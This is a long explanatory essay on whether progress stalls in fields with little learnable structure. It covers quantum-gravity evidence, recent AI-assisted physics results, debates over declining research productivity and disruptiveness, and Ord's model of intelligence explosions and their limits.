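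All these results assume that physicists could calculate the exact properties of any vacuum they chose. They can't yet, because string theory has no complete definition. The difficulty of the search may therefore limit them later, but it doesn't explain why they are stuck now.

### Whether thought alone can find the laws

Progress may be slow because the laws are too complicated for us, or for any mind, to work out. There is some reason to doubt this, since physicists have repeatedly reduced calculations with thousands of terms to short formulas. But they mostly report the cases they managed to simplify, and short formulas within known theories don't guarantee that a deeper theory is short.

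Another explanation is that the laws are simple but the deciding evidence is missing. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, takes this view. It argues that a valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, but a consistent physical theory may describe a universe that isn't ours. Some evidence would take too much energy to produce, and some would take too long to observe. If a law had an effect that repeated only once every few billion years, nobody would have seen it happen twice.

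The most optimistic view is that relativity and quantum mechanics are so hard to combine that only one theory does it consistently, and that enough thought would find it without new data. Its supporters usually cite Einstein. Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a Google DeepMind team on mathematics and reasoning, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Brown* (2024) that general relativity was, to a first approximation, the work of one person thinking very hard about elevators and beetles.

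Einstein had more evidence than that. He built on special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time, which fitted the result of an 1887 experiment. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for signs of the Earth moving through the ether, the invisible substance thought to carry light, and found none. That result alone did not rule out the ether. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it. The finished version of his theory predicts the same measurements as special relativity, and physicists chose special relativity because it didn't need an ether that nobody could detect.

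Einstein had two important facts about gravity to work from when he developed general relativity. Experimenters had shown to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, which supported his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

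Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that this was far too little evidence for a system that learns by reducing its prediction error. Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times in a century, so 43 arcseconds is an error of eight parts in 100 million, and correcting it would hardly change a program's average error. Zahavy concludes that Einstein made a creative leap to new assumptions, and that today's language models can't make such leaps, though they might work out the consequences if given the assumptions.

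He is right that Einstein wasn't fitting a curve to a large dataset. But a small error that nobody can explain may matter more to physicists than a million successful predictions. Einstein's own mistakes show this. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered equations close to the right ones, wrongly decided that they failed to reproduce Newton's law, and published a different theory. It gave Mercury an extra 18 arcseconds instead of 43, which was one of his reasons for abandoning it. In November 1915 his corrected equations gave 43 without any adjustment to make them fit.

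Gunnar Nordström's 1913 theory of gravity, a rival to Einstein's, was also consistent with special relativity and with Newton's law for weak gravity, and its mathematics was simpler. But it predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction and that the sun would not bend starlight. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars during an eclipse and found that the sun does bend their light. Physicists had reached at least two good theories by reasoning, and they used a few observations to choose between them.

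Einstein's example therefore supports the weaker claim that a very good theorist may need only a little evidence if it bears on the right question. Quantum gravity has no equivalent of Mercury's orbit yet. The optimists could still be right, because quantum mechanics may rule out far more candidate theories than Newton's law and special relativity did, but nobody can confirm this while the main candidates are unfinished.

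### Evidence that is still arriving

Planned colliders will remain far below the Planck energy. Under CERN's schedule, the LHC stopped in mid-2026 for upgrades and will restart in 2030. It will then produce several times as many collisions, which helps physicists find rare events, but at almost the same energy. CERN is also considering a 91-kilometer ring that would collide electrons with their antiparticles from the 2040s, then protons from the 2070s. The proton collisions would reach about 8.5 × 10⁴ GeV, six times the LHC's energy, but the Planck energy is another 10¹⁴ times higher. These machines could discover new particles that a final theory has to explain, but they would not test quantum gravity directly.

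The early universe may have left evidence of quantum gravity. Many cosmologists believe it expanded extremely fast in its first moments, possibly at energies of up to 10¹⁶ GeV. At that upper energy, quantum-gravity effects would have been around one part in a million instead of one in 10³⁰. Gravitational waves from that time would have left a faint swirling pattern in the oldest light in the sky. Telescopes have so far only put an upper limit on the pattern's strength, and Japan's space agency plans to launch a satellite called LiteBIRD in the 2030s to look for it.

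Galaxy surveys test whether the cosmological constant is really constant. In March 2025, researchers using the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona reported signs that dark energy, whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion, has weakened over time. The result was 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations from a constant value, depending on which supernova data they included. Physicists usually require five for a discovery. More data should come from Europe's Euclid telescope, whose first large data release was scheduled for October 2026, and from the Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey in Chile. If the effect is real, it would count against theories in which our universe sits in a settled vacuum, and it might favor something like Halverson and Ruehle's near-vacuums.

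A single observation can eliminate many theories, as one of gravitational waves did in 2017. Detectors picked up waves from two colliding neutron stars, and a flash of gamma rays arrived 1.7 seconds later, after a journey of 130 million years. The close arrival times showed that gravity travels at the speed of light to within about one part in 10¹⁵, but many theories that explained dark energy by changing gravity had predicted a different speed. In January 2025 the LIGO detectors recorded their clearest signal up to then, from two merging black holes. The final black hole had a larger surface area than the original two combined, as Hawking had predicted in 1971. Europe's space-based detector LISA, planned for launch in 2035, is designed to detect waves from much heavier black holes. Such observations test general relativity very well, but the quantum corrections for such large objects are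 far too small to detect.

Laboratory experiments might at least show whether gravity is quantum at all. In one proposal from 2017, two tiny particles float side by side, each in a superposition of two places. If gravity is quantum, it can entangle them, meaning that measurements on the two become linked in a way classical physics can't explain. The effect depends on

φ ≈ Gm²t/(ħd),

where m is each particle's mass, d is their closest distance, t is how long they float, G is the strength of gravity and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For two particles of 10⁻¹⁴ kg that float 0.2 mm apart for 2.5 seconds, φ is about 0.8, which is large enough to measure. The heaviest particles that experimenters have put in two clearly separate places are clusters of sodium atoms of about 3 × 10⁻²² kg. Because φ grows with the square of the mass, the effect for those would be about 10¹⁵ times smaller.

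Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London thinks gravity may not be quantum. In his theory, spacetime stays classical but fluctuates at random, so an object's measured weight should vary very slightly. One proposed test is to weigh a one-kilogram standard extremely precisely, according to Index's *A klasszikus téridővel egyesítenék a fizikát* (2023). The physicist Carlo Rovelli bet against the theory at odds of 5,000 to 1. Researchers are still designing experiments that could settle the question, according to Fakti.bg's *Physicist challenges search for quantum gravity*.

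Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, doubts how much such tests would reveal. In *(Blinkered) Visions in Quantum Gravity*, he argues that they are relevant to how quantum measurement works but not to what gravity is made of at the smallest scale. The tests probably couldn't distinguish string theory from loop quantum gravity, since both treat gravity as quantum. But a negative result in the entanglement experiment would be a serious problem for both.

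### What AI has contributed to theoretical physics

AI systems have become very good at calculations within known theories. An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and some of its answers exposed mistakes in the experts' solutions, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*. Progress was quick. In 2025 the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of a black hole equation, which he had recently worked out himself. It succeeded only after he gave it an easier version of the problem.

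Lupsasca then joined OpenAI, and early in 2026 he and three other physicists used its models on an unanswered question about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists describe a collision by its amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability. Calculating an amplitude directly takes about n! terms for n gluons, or 3.6 million for ten. Each gluon spins in one of two directions relative to its motion, labeled plus and minus. Physicists had generally assumed that if only one gluon is minus, the simplest part of the amplitude is zero.

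Guevara and colleagues noticed that the usual argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way. They worked out formulas for up to six gluons, and the six-gluon formula had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro then guessed a short formula for any number of gluons in one special case, where the core of the amplitude is always 1, −1 or 0. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model proved the formula after running for 12 hours, and that the physicists spent a week checking the proof by hand and writing the paper. Andrew Strominger, one of the four physicists, said they might have found a clever trick themselves the next day, or never.

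This was a real discovery, but within the existing theory of gluons. The alignment requires either momenta that are complex numbers or a mathematical spacetime with two time dimensions, so it can't occur in ordinary spacetime. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) later confirmed that outside such special cases, these amplitudes are zero for more than three particles.

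In October 2026 Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to work on a fifty-year-old gap in the Standard Model. Physicists can define the strong force exactly by replacing spacetime with a grid of points and then shrinking the spacing. This method is hard to apply to the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Martin Lüscher solved this problem for a simpler kind of force in 1998, and Craig claims in a 123-page paper to extend Lüscher's method to the Standard Model. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit, who is usually critical of OpenAI's physics claims, called the problem important, though he had not tried to follow the details. If the proof is right, it strengthens the mathematical basis of a theory that physicists already believe.

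Chandrasekaran's paper, from November 2026, is the only one of these to propose a theory of quantum gravity. He works at OpenAI and Stanford, and developed the calculations with Astra over several months, using about 400 million tokens. He describes a region by data on its boundary, which consists of the paths that light takes into and out of the region, instead of starting with ripples on a fixed spacetime. He solves Einstein's constraints on that boundary before applying the rules of quantum mechanics.

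His main check is the creation and destruction of a pair of gravitons. The usual method, which expands the answer in powers of gravity's strength, gives infinity, but his complete formula is finite. A much simpler sum shows how this can happen:

∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + gx)] = ln[(1 + g)/g].

For g = 0.01 the answer is about 4.6. If you expand in powers of g before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/x, which is infinite, so the infinity comes from the order of the steps. Chandrasekaran claims that something similar is true of gravity. He also claims that his theory gives the Bekenstein-Hawking entropy and, at low energies, Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections.

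Other physicists have been skeptical. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) reports a critic's objection that the paper assumes its quantum theory respects a basic symmetry of general relativity, that physical results don't depend on the choice of coordinates, without proving that a consistent theory with this symmetry exists. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that the theory covers only empty space, relies on a step the paper calls heuristic, and predicts nothing anyone can currently measure. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Oppenheim, who has a rival theory, said the new one solved none of the serious problems, and that Woit dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed by the amount of calculation,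 which he thought would once have taken years.

Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) covers a paper in which an OpenAI researcher used GPT-6 Astra to propose a theory of quantum gravity. Nobody had independently confirmed the paper at the time, and no program like Lean can check whether its physical assumptions are true. For now, it can at most add one more candidate theory. It suggests that AI will make new candidates much easier to produce, while checking them remains slow. Sky News Arabia describes another experiment in which ChatGPT and Claude drafted a physics paper together in hours, and people then needed weeks to check it.

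### Hassabis's general-relativity test

Hassabis suggests training an AI system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Hassabis and Manyika). "For now, the answer is clearly no," he says. Brown thinks this may be the last thing language models learn to do. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test sets the bar at superintelligence, since almost no human could pass it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of trial for other scientific breakthroughs.

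The test suits fundamental physics because the evidence was thin and we know the answer. It is also easier than it sounds. By 1910, mathematicians had developed the tools for describing curved spaces, astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit, and Einstein had published special relativity. In 1907 he had also published his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, which Zahavy considers the hardest leap. The system would therefore start with that idea and have to do the rest, including avoiding Nordström's theory.

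The best-known attempt at something similar is Machina Mirabilis, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it the results of experiments that had led to relativity and quantum mechanics. It sometimes came close, for instance by suggesting that light comes in separate pieces, but Berecki reports in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* that it discovered neither theory. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because the model had only 3.3 billion parameters and about 22 billion tokens of training text, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, while leading models learn from trillions. Even a large company would struggle to do better, because so little text survives from before 1910. It would also have to remove every later edition, footnote or scanning label that revealed the answer.

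*Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, from Britain's research funding agency ARIA, describes a test that avoids both problems. An AI system enters virtual worlds with invented laws of physics and has to discover those laws by designing experiments. It can't have read the answers anywhere, and it can run experiments that would decide between its theories, which nobody can yet do for quantum gravity.

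## Whether research yields less for the same effort

Most fields have more evidence to work with than quantum gravity, and their researchers can keep running experiments. But if a field were running out of learnable structure, each new experiment would tend to reveal less than earlier ones, so the field's research productivity (its rate of progress divided by research effort) would fall. Economists have found such a fall nearly everywhere they have looked, though research productivity can fall in a field that isn't running out of discoveries.

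### Eighteen times the effort for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) made the best-known measurements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured progress as percentage growth wherever they could. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They counted each doubling as the same amount of progress, whether a chip went from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 or from 2 billion to 4 billion.

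They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. A company that spends $10 million a year on research when such workers earn $100,000 a year counts as having 100 "effective researchers", even if some of the money pays for equipment.

From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors per chip grew at a steady 35% a year, while the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 was therefore producing an eighteenth as much growth as in 1971. Other ways of counting the industry's spending put the rise in researchers between 8-fold and 26-fold.

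| Field | Measure of progress | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Fell 52-fold |
| Cotton, including pest and weed control, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Rose about 1.7-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number approved in the US | Fell 5-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved per clinical trial | Fell 25-fold |
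| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Growth in output from the same labor and capital | Fell 41-fold |

The disease figures are the least reliable. Bloom and colleagues could not find research spending for each disease, so they counted publications instead. For cancer, research productivity fell 4.8-fold if they counted only clinical trials, but 1.2-fold if they counted all publications. Scientists may also have split the same amount of research into more papers.

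The economy as a whole did not grow faster as research effort rose 23-fold. It should have if new industries, such as electricity and then computers, had made up for diminishing returns within each industry.

Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity at more than 85% of the American companies they studied. In 2020, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the company-level analysis for China and Germany and found declines there too.

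### Whether percentage growth is the right measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. By that measure, chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, because growth stayed at 35% a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. But a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as in 1971, so 35% growth meant adding about three million times as many each year, or about 165,000 times as many per researcher. Corn research became less productive by either measure. Yields only about doubled, and the bushels per acre that each researcher added fell about 25-fold.

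Percentage growth is a sensible measure for economists, who want to know what keeps incomes growing. It is less useful for judging whether a field has run out of things to discover, and chip designers clearly had not run out.

Growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to research. In the 2025 working paper *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and colleagues followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that researchers were producing more patents each. Patents vary greatly in value, so this doesn't refute Bloom and colleagues, but it suggests that growth is a poor measure of how many ideas people are having.

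### Jones's equation for the growth of knowledge

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed a model of this process in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the stock of knowledge or technology, dA/dt is how fast it grows, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ = ½, they make only 1.41 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

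growth rate = δ L^λ / A^β.

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 2. When A doubles, the same number of researchers produces a quarter of the previous growth rate, so the field needs four times as many researchers to keep the growth rate steady. If A grows at 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, and the number of researchers has to grow by about 4% a year. If λ were ½ instead, the field would need 16 times as many researchers for each doubling.

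Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because the technology advanced so far, even though each advance made the next only slightly harder. Bloom and colleagues estimate β, the rate at which research gets harder as technology advances, at about 0.2 for chips. Each doubling took about 14% more effort than the previous one, which compounded to an 18-fold rise in effort over 43 years. For the whole economy they estimate β at 3.4, so each doubling of productivity takes more than ten times the research effort of the previous one.

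These estimates assume that λ = 1. The data determine only the ratio of β to λ, so if λ were ½, each estimate of β would be half as large. Duplicated effort would then explain part of the decline, and better coordination might reduce it.

### Why a rising cost is not a ceiling

In Jones's equation, knowledge keeps doubling as long as anyone is doing research. With β = 2 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling takes four times as long as the one before.

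More researchers can make up for each one achieving less. Suppose AI multiplied the world's research effort by a thousand and it then stayed there. Based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, growth would at first be much faster than today. By the time it had slowed to today's rate, productivity would be nearly eight times as high as today. At a steady 1.5% a year, reaching that level would take about 135 years.

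A field may also have a ceiling that no amount of effort can raise. Antarctica, first sighted by sailors in 1820, was the last continent left to find, and a thousand times as many ships would not have found another. Ord points out that A may have an upper limit, either in principle or in practice. One way to include a limit A* is to multiply the right side of Jones's equation by (1 − A/A*), which slows progress by only a tenth when A is 10% of A* and stops it when A reaches A*. At 99% of the limit, a field needs 100 times as many researchers to progress as fast as it would without the limit, even if none of them duplicate each other's work.

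Far below a limit, the two versions of the equation are almost identical, so the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured can't show whether a limit exists. A field close to a ceiling should need ever larger increases in effort for each improvement. Drug research and cancer research each became more productive for a while, so neither was simply using up a fixed stock of discoveries. Drug research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but recovered enough by 2014 that the overall decline was 5-fold. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined.

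### Rival explanations of the decline

Researchers may have made the easy discoveries first. This is the only common explanation that has much to do with the structure of the fields themselves. If it is right, young fields should do better than old ones, and there is some evidence that they do. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) cites studies that found papers in AI and fetal surgery becoming more likely to break with earlier work.

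A second possibility is that researchers now have to learn more before they can contribute, which the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. He found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. But lost time alone can't explain much of the decline. A scientist who finishes training at 35 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses a quarter of their productive years, while research productivity in chips fell by about 94%. To explain the rest, the burden would have to reduce productivity in another way, perhaps by making people specialize so narrowly that nobody sees how two fields connect.

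Researchers may also be searching too narrowly. In 2023, when Park, Leahey and Funk first reported a decline in disruptive work, they linked it to scientists and inventors drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. If everyone in a field builds on the same papers, they may miss discoveries that would be easy to make by building on different work.

Institutions may instead be to blame. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may do "defensive" research, which protects their market position but produces little that is new. Academic funding also matters. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similar biologists on shorter government grants. The Hughes group produced influential papers at a much higher rate. But institutions could explain a decades-long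 decline only if they had kept getting worse.

### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

The 2023 study by Park, Leahey and Funk covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to The Economist. It concluded that both had become much less disruptive since the middle of the 20th century. The researchers assumed that a disruptive discovery makes the work before it irrelevant, so later authors cite the discovery but not the papers it built on. Their measure, the CD index, is

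CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If a = 6, b = 2 and c = 2, the index is 0.4. The index ranges from −1 to 1.

If a database is missing a paper's reference list, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. In August 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, who found about 970,000 papers with this score. Most had no references in the database, but when the critics checked a random sample of 100, 93 did have references. Such errors are more common for older papers, so they make the past look more disruptive than it was. The critics' university, VUB in Brussels, claims in a statement that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. The title of their article claims only that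 such artefacts "can partially drive" it.

In their reply, Park and colleagues removed every paper without references from the critics' database and found that average disruptiveness still fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also argue that the critics' database is the faulty one. Of the 100 papers the critics checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database behind the 2023 study's main results, and it listed references for 45 of them. The critics' data also included *Curious George* picture books. The critics answer that their result also holds in a reconstruction of the Web of Science data, but Funk says they reconstructed it improperly. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Web of Science is not openly available.

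The missing references therefore exaggerated the decline but probably don't explain all of it. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raise a problem that would remain even if every record were correct. As scientists publish more papers, they also produce more citations. If 20 more papers cite only the references in the example above, the index drops from 0.4 to 0.13, although the paper is no less original. The Economist reports that Petersen and colleagues reanalyzed the data and claimed disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found that many citations were missing from the patent data. After they corrected for this, disruption was increasing in several areas of information technology.

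On the other side, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies of whether innovation is becoming less disruptive, and most of them report a decline. Some use the wording of papers, or how often new firms displace old ones, instead of citations. This is better evidence than more argument about the index. However, Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the list's five authors, and studies that share databases and methods can share errors.

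Some decline probably remains, but its size is very uncertain. It also wouldn't mean that breakthroughs had stopped. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says breakthroughs make up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. If their number stayed the same while the number of papers grew tenfold, their share would fall by 90%.

### Which of these problems AI could relieve

AI could help most with the burden of knowledge. A language model trained on the literature of many fields can explain one of them to a newcomer in an afternoon, and can point a specialist to a method from another field that they might not otherwise find. If the burden is a major cause of the decline, researchers who use AI should start making discoveries younger and in smaller teams.

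The same system would not restore an exhausted field, because reading all the existing research doesn't create more to discover. If discoveries remain but take more effort, AI can supply that effort, although many copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do. AI could also make new experiments possible or open up new fields.

AI is unlikely to fix bad institutions by itself, and may make some of them worse. If universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, and AI makes papers easier to write, researchers will publish more of them whether or not they have more to report.

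It isn't clear whether AI will broaden or narrow the search. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025) that scientists who started using language models cited more books and more recent, less famous work. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews a study of 41 million papers that links AI use to narrower topics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63% and reduces their engagement with one another by 22%, as work moves toward areas with plenty of data. Both findings could be true, since each scientist may read more widely while more of them crowd into the same few subjects. This crowding would hurt fields with little data, even if they have plenty left to discover.

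### What researchers have measured so far

Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used a program to detect abstracts that a language model had probably helped write. After an author's first such abstract, their output rose by 36% to 60% relative to similar authors, depending on the preprint archive.

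The economists Thomas Renault, Antonin Bergeaud and Clément Bosquet objected that this method can show an increase where none exists. Suppose an author's rate of work never changes and the detector flags papers at random. The month before the first flagged paper always has no flagged papers, so it is likely to have few papers of any kind. Later months will look busier by comparison. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) concludes that the original method does not establish a productivity benefit, though one may exist.

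Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the problem is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. Among authors whose papers the detector had flagged in 2023, output was 17% to 25% higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, though some of this could be a general rise in publishing. A stricter comparison, whose control group included authors who adopted the tools later, gave an increase of about 7%. These figures are more believable than the original ones, but they don't prove, and the researchers don't claim, that AI caused the increase, because ambitious authors may adopt new tools first.

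More papers also don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Papers written without AI were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference when their writing was more complex, but papers written with AI were less likely to be. Reviewers can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of careful work, and may have to spend more time finding the papers worth reading.

A randomized experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took about 31,000 preprints from early 2024, chose half at random, and emailed their authors AI-written feedback. Those authors posted 12.55% more revisions over the next month than the others did. Because revisions were rare, this amounts to about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was clearest for less experienced authors and those outside English-speaking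 countries, as one would expect if AI replaces advice that other scientists get from colleagues. But the experiment measured only revisions, which need not contain new findings.

These results all concern AI used mainly for writing and feedback, and they come from models much weaker than those that solved Erdős problems in 2026. Researchers' use of AI is also changing quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in a sample from August. To find out whether AI is raising research productivity, someone would have to repeat Bloom and colleagues' calculation in a field where AI does much of the research, and count the cost of compute as part of the effort.

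## How the argument enters forecasts of AI progress

A forecast of AI progress may be about how well AI systems do on tests, how fast AI research advances, or how much science and the economy produce. These outcomes depend on different fields, so a field with too little learnable structure might make one forecast wrong without affecting another.

Test scores depend only on the fields that the tests cover. A test needs answers that someone can check, so its designers usually leave out questions that nobody can answer. An AI system's scores could keep rising even if it never managed to unite relativity with quantum mechanics. Rising scores are therefore weak evidence against Cowen's doubt.

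The speed of AI research depends mainly on software and machine learning, not on fields like quantum gravity. The most useful regularity in those two fields is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as with scaling laws. If that stopped being true, researchers would have to test every idea on a full-sized model, and progress would slow no matter how clever they were.

Output in science and the economy depends on many more fields, including medicine, energy and farming, and on how fast people can build things and get them approved. Reed doubts that success in AI research will carry over to these fields, because a system needs a source of problems to get good at solving them, and the only source in these fields is slow contact with the real world.

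### Feeding AI labor back into AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Ord examines when this could happen, starting from Jones's equation for the growth of knowledge. A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute. If AI systems do all the research and have compute C to run on, the amount of research labor is

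L = CA.

Doubling the software's efficiency is like doubling the number of researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

λ is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. If compute stays fixed, each doubling of A multiplies A's growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

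Ord doesn't pick values for λ and β, but Bloom and colleagues' estimates for two other areas show how much these values matter. Both estimates assume λ = 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year in each area.

| | As in computer chips (β = 0.2) | As in the whole economy (β = 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.8 | −1.4 |
| Second doubling | 7 months | 5 years |
| Third doubling | 4 months | 28 years |
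| Fourth doubling | 2 months | 147 years |
| Long run | Infinite after 2 years and 4 months | Ever slower, but never stops |

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed in 2025 that λ/β for AI software was between 0.4 and 3.6. An explosion needs a ratio above 1, so their range allows for an explosion or none. If machine learning were running short of learnable structure, β would rise as A grew, and an explosion that had begun could slow and stop.

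Automating all of AI research is therefore not enough to produce an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction, reserving the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labor or training compute. A mere feedback loop, in which today's technology helps build tomorrow's, is very common. Two of the paper's nine authors work at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, and say in a METR research note (2026) that they study self-improvement to forecast capabilities.

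Experiments also need compute, and more AI researchers can't necessarily replace it. Whitfill and Wu tested this on data from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Extra research labor made up for scarce compute in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter. If the second version is right, Ord's equation overstates how easily an intelligence explosion could happen.

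Cowen objects to Jones's whole approach. He told Patel that it relies too much on one factor, the number of people, and pointed out that Renaissance Florence achieved what it did with a population of about 60,000. He thought the quality of the best people and institutions mattered more. This is a good objection to counting people, but it is weaker for software, because a company can copy its best AI researcher as many times as its compute allows.

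### Why each generation takes time

The explosive column in the table implies that once efficiency had risen 10,000-fold, a further hundred-millionfold improvement would take only 13 hours. This is absurd, because no company could design, train and test a series of new models in that time.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". A finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount, can't add up to infinity. So efficiency can become infinite by some date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit before then. For example, if the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years.

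Ord thinks the generation time will almost certainly hit a minimum. If it can't fall below three months and each generation doubles efficiency, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year, and the hundred-millionfold improvement would take nearly seven years. That is still extraordinarily fast, but people would have time to notice and respond.

The loops take very different amounts of time. Redesigning the software around a model, such as its prompts and tools, can take seconds. A better way to pre-train models (the long first stage of training, mostly on text) takes months to develop, and a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham expects AI agents to do well where they can try many ideas cheaply, as with prompts, and worse at pre-training, where it is expensive to find out whether a change works at scale. Ord doubts that the quick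 loops can produce much progress on their own, because an agent that keeps redesigning its own tools still runs on the same model.

He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a few years of fast progress. If a system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but it would not necessarily reach infinity in finite time. No measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion will continue, or that one will never start.

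### Where progress might level off

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, would lose some unfair games, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star to supply energy.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may make poor use of its compute.
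- **Training data.** Some skills may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down.
- **The starting point.** Something about the first AI system in the series may stop the process early.

Among the limits on AI progress, only those on intelligence itself follow from a field's lack of structure. Missing data can look like a lack of structure, but people can sometimes collect the data. The other limits concern the learner or its resources, and a better design or more energy would raise them.

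Ord's equation also describes efficiency rather than intelligence. He says that even a system with unlimited efficiency might do no better in fields where no program can judge its answers.

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow AI progress after systems reach human level, along with something that might counteract each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counteract it |
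|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good text | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Cost | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Method | Large neural networks aren't enough | New designs, which today's AI could help to find |
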